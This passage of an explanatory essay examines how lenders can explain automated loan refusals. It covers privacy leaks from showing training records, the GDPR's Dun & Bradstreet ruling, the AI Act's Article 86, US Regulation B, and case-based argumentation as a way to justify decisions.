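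An outsider who chose queries carefully could recover far more than one record. Shokri and colleagues reconstructed 1,790 of the 1,800 dog and fish photos. The same technique recovered only 4% to 5% of the census and hospital records, and another technique recovered roughly 8% and 11%.

Other kinds of explanation can leak information too. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, cites a case in which a readable surrogate was more vulnerable than the original model. But an attacker using surrogates or feature attributions usually has to infer who was in the training data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls showing influential training examples a direct breach of privacy.

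The lender could alter the records before showing them, but this makes them less faithful. If it rounds C's income up to 20,000, C's distance from Q falls from 1.4 to 1.0, and the refusal looks better supported than it was. The altered record also no longer matches the hash the lender published. Averages have similar problems and can still reveal individuals. If the letter gives 15,500 as the average income of two defaulters, C, who earned 16,000, can work out that D earned 15,000.

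Using an invented borrower as the comparison case protects the privacy of the real borrowers in the lender's file. But an invented borrower has no repayment history, so the lender can only report what its model would decide about them.

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result, usually by adding random noise during training. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) proposes it as a defence for explanations and notes how little work there has been on reducing these leaks. Differential privacy is hard to combine with explanations that name influential cases. Under the lender's three-case vote, removing C turns Q's refusal into an approval, and differential privacy is meant to prevent that kind of dependence on one record. To adopt it, the lender would have to change how it makes decisions, and the guarantee still wouldn't cover C's record if the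 letter printed it.

Shokri and colleagues expect that safer explanations will generally be worse. The lender could avoid some of that loss by sending Q rounded or invented cases, clearly labelled, and letting an auditor bound by confidentiality compare them with the originals. C's details would then stay private, but Q would have to take the auditor's word that the real cases supported the refusal.

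## Legal reasons and arguments from precedent

If Q asks the lender for an explanation, the law may specify what the answer must contain. EU and US rules give applicants different rights, so an auditor checking the lender's compliance has to know what kind of explanation each rule requires.

### Automated decisions under EU privacy law

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman called CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The credit agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested her credit standing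 was very good.

The Court ruled that people in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must make clear which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. For a credit score, the Court suggested that saying how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

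The words "actually applied" come close to making faithfulness a legal requirement. The lender could meet that requirement with a model-based explanation, since the lender's rule fits in one sentence. A surrogate would be riskier, because it describes a procedure that the lender did not apply. A counterfactual, such as "Q would have got the loan with one missed payment", is close to what the Court suggested.

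Comparison cases alone would almost certainly fail, because listing C, D and A doesn't explain how the formula used Q's data. If the lender decided by a vote of the three nearest borrowers, the cases would be part of the procedure, but the lender would still have to state this in the letter and explain how it measured similarity. The official guidelines that the Court cites recommend "real, tangible examples", but these are meant to illustrate a decision's consequences.

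An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive her data, the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges of data that get the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of other people's scores, calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Court of Justice did not say that she was entitled to such a list. When an explanation would reveal other people's data or trade secrets, the company must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Under this ruling, a lender that considered C's record too private to show Q would have to let the regulator or a court decide.

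### Article 86 of the AI Act

Loan officers often make the final decision after looking at a score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (*Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, and the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If such a decision significantly affects people in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated refusals.

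None of the three strategies explains the system's role, so the lender would have to say separately whether the officer could overrule the score. A feature-based explanation could supply the main elements of the decision if the officer simply followed the score. Comparison cases would count as a main element only if the officer or the system had relied on them.

In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which define high-risk systems and set out what their makers and users must do. For the listed uses, including credit, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The regulation neither amends nor postpones Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Article 86 already applies because the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 is unchanged, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms.

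Article 86 may not help Q yet, though. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so one could argue that no lender has a high-risk system until they take effect. The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. Under it, the Act applies to high-risk systems introduced before the high-risk rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, a private lender that installed its model in 2026 and left it unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. A court could read the provisions differently.

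### Specific reasons under US law

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and they can't say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The duty to give specific reasons is in the Act itself, so only Congress can repeal it. The recent removal of disparate impact liability from Regulation B doesn't affect it.

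To meet this duty, a lender needs something like feature attribution. The official commentary on Regulation B has long accepted two ways of finding the principal reasons: comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. A and B are the closest examples of applicants who only just passed. Compared with their average, Q is 0.1 points worse on income and 2 points worse on missed payments. Compared with the average for all six past borrowers, Q loses points only on missed payments. Both methods give missed payments as the principal reason, but they could give different reasons if there were more inputs.

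A letter that lists only C, D and A leaves Q to guess the reason. The comparison with A suggests that missed payments were the problem, but C and D also had low incomes. Even if Q guesses correctly, the lender hasn't stated a reason.

### How legal experts judged explanations

For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues asked specialists in data protection law to judge explanations of a loan refusal. They approached about thirty and received nine usable questionnaires, then held six interviews of about half an hour each. Participants took the role of a bank's legal adviser. The bank's model, a random forest trained on German credit data, had refused two customers, one of whom it had wrongly classified as high-risk.

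Every participant saw a SHAP chart of the features that most influenced the model's decisions overall. Each also saw two of three explanations of the decision about a particular customer: a SHAP chart for that customer, a table of counterfactuals from a program called DiCE, and a pair of rules from a program called LORE. One LORE rule described why the model refused the customer, and the other what would have reversed the refusal.

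| Explanation | Answered by | Main judgment |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | little help in understanding the decision or contesting it |
| SHAP, one customer | 8 | evenly split on contesting; clearly inadequate for checking lawfulness |
| DiCE counterfactuals | 6 | narrow majority thought it suitable for contesting; inadequate for checking lawfulness |
| LORE rules | 4 | opinions ranged from no help to very helpful |

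Participants generally found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. Whether the refusal had been correct made no particular difference. Participants asked for plain text alongside the charts, and several preferred general and individual explanations combined.

One participant thought that the counterfactuals would make a customer happy but did not help to assess the risk of discrimination. The Court of Justice has since suggested that information of this kind could be enough to satisfy a right to information. The two views are compatible, because an explanation can satisfy that right without showing that the decision was lawful.

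These results are only a rough guide to legal opinion because the study had so few participants, and it didn't test comparison cases. But two interviewees wanted explanations to include a justification. One complained that the arguments a person would want to make are "not the lines of argumentation that are in most of these."

### Arguing from past cases

Lawyers often argue by citing a precedent, and their opponents reply that the new case is different. Researchers in AI and law have built programs that argue this way since HYPO, an early system for US trade secrets disputes. Prakken and Ratsma, in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, apply the method to machine learning by treating the training data as decided cases. Their program needs the training data, the model's output for the new case, and which outcome each factor favours. For loans, a lower income and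 more missed payments both count towards refusal, but nobody has to specify how much one weighs against the other.

The program presents the argument as a game between one side that defends the decision and one that attacks it. For Q's refusal, it would go like this:

1. The defender cites a past case with the same outcome and as few relevant differences as possible. C qualifies. F does not, because Q is a better risk than F on both factors.
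2. The attacker lists the relevant differences. Q earns 30,000, while C earned only 16,000. A difference that made Q a worse risk than C wouldn't count, since it would strengthen the case for refusal.
3. The attacker can also cite a case with the opposite outcome. A earned as much as Q, missed one payment and repaid.
4. The defender answers the difference in income by pointing to something that compensates for it. If Q had missed more payments than C, that would do. But they missed the same number, so the defender can only assert that the difference doesn't matter.
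5. The defender answers A by changing C's income to match Q's. This creates an imaginary precedent, someone who earned 30,000, missed two payments and defaulted. It fits Q exactly, so A no longer undermines the argument.

The attacker has no moves left, so the defender wins. However, Prakken and Ratsma prove that the defender can always win if there is a suitable case to cite and the rules allow bare assertions like the one in step 4. An auditor learns from the game which assumptions the decision needs. Here, the lender must assume that someone who earns 30,000 would default just as C did on 16,000.

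The lender could defend an approval equally well by citing A. The attacker would point out that Q missed one more payment than A, and the lender would have to assert that this doesn't matter.

A defender needs no such assumption when the outcome is forced. An outcome is forced if some past case had that outcome and the new case is at least as strong for it on every factor. For Q, the comparison comes out as follows:

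| Past borrower | Outcome | Q at least as strong for that outcome on income? | On missed payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | repaid | yes (equal) | no |
| B | repaid | no | no |
| C | defaulted | no | yes (equal) |
| D | defaulted | no | yes (equal) |
| E | repaid | no | no |
| F | defaulted | no | no |

No row has two yeses, so the records don't force the lender to refuse or approve Q. C and D would force the lender to refuse someone who earned 14,000 and had missed two payments. If the lender's file also contained H, who earned 28,000, missed two payments and repaid, H would force the lender to approve Q.

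This test gives a verdict less often than a vote of the nearest neighbours. The six records force a verdict for only 11 of the 24 invented applicants used to test the missed-payments surrogate, and all 11 verdicts agree with the lender's rule. The vote gives a verdict for all 24 and gets five wrong.

### Tests on three data sets

Prakken and Ratsma tried the method on descriptions of mushrooms, records of telephone customers who stayed or left, and applications to a master's programme. They used correlations to determine which outcome each factor favoured. Then they treated each case in turn as the new one, with the others as precedents.

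| | Mushrooms | Telephone customers | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Average number of equally good precedents | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| True outcome forced | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Opposite outcome forced | 1.2% | 51.6% | 20.2% |

When dozens of precedents are equally good, the choice of which to show is somewhat arbitrary, and a lender could pick the one that makes it look best.

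The last row matters more to an auditor because it shows that, for about half of the telephone customers, the records forced the wrong outcome, usually alongside the right one. A firm could then cite an apparently unanswerable precedent for whatever its model decided. When Prakken and Ratsma used a real classifier's predictions, the records forced the predicted outcome for 97% of its correct predictions about telephone customers and 94% of its incorrect ones. The gap was wider for admissions, at 95% and 69%.

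Conflicting precedents are still a useful warning. The classifier for telephone customers had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.72 on cases where the records conflicted, compared with 0.89 on the rest. An auditor should therefore check whether the records also force the opposite outcome.

In smaller samples of up to 500 cases per data set, the defender rarely had to rely on bare assertion. Only one case in 1,500 was like Q's, where all of the best precedents required bare assertion. Q's case is unusual because the lender has so few records and only two factors.

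The method also assumes that each factor always points the same way, whatever the other factors are. It can't handle blood pressure, for example, where both high and low values suggest illness. Prakken and Ratsma did not test the explanations on people, and they doubt that cases with as many as 22 features would be easy to follow.

### When a justification is enough

Prakken and Ratsma say that their program justifies a decision without explaining how the model made it. The program does not examine the model's internal workings, so it would produce the same argument for Q's refusal if the lender had decided at random. Rudin worries that a separate explanation system might lead people away from a model's correct predictions. Prakken and Ratsma reply that their system makes no predictions of its own and only finds the assumptions under which the model's prediction is justified.

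That is enough for an auditor checking whether a decision is consistent with the records. If H is in the file and the lender refuses Q, the lender should have to explain why Q is a worse risk than H, however its model works. Applicants could use the same argument when they exercise their GDPR right to contest a fully automated decision. "You lent to H, who earned less than I do" is the kind of argument that the legal experts missed.

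An argument from precedent is not enough for an auditor who needs to know what the lender actually did. Suppose the lender refused an applicant because of immigration status, as Massachusetts alleged Earnest did, and the applicant earned 14,000 and had missed two payments. C forces the refusal, so the argument from precedent would be flawless but would hide the real reason. Under the GDPR, a lender that gave this argument as its explanation would not have described the procedure it actually applied, and under US law it would have stated the wrong reason.

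The comparison with legal precedent is also loose. A precedent has authority because a court decided it after hearing both sides. Nobody decided that C would default, so the default gives the lender some evidence about the risk but no authority to refuse anyone else. The comparison is closer when the training data record past decisions instead of outcomes, but precedents can then pass on old discrimination. If loan officers used to refuse women whom they would have approved as men, treating those refusals as precedents would require more refusals like them.

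Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, are more optimistic. They assess explanations based on examples, rules and arguments, as well as hybrids, against the GDPR and the AI Act, and conclude that computational argumentation is best placed to meet both technical and legal demands for transparency. Their main reason is that legal conclusions are open to challenge and depend on values, which a system can represent by setting out arguments and counterarguments. Examples leave readers to work out the underlying rule. (The paper says Article 86 of the AI Act applies from August 2027, which is a year too late.)

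This is a good case for using argumentation when people contest decisions, but a weaker account of what the law requires a lender to disclose, at least when another model made the decision. Prajescu and Confalonieri list testing in real judicial settings as future work. A lender could avoid the mismatch by using the argument to make the decision, approving or refusing only when the records force an outcome and sending everyone else to a loan officer. With six records, Q would go to the officer.
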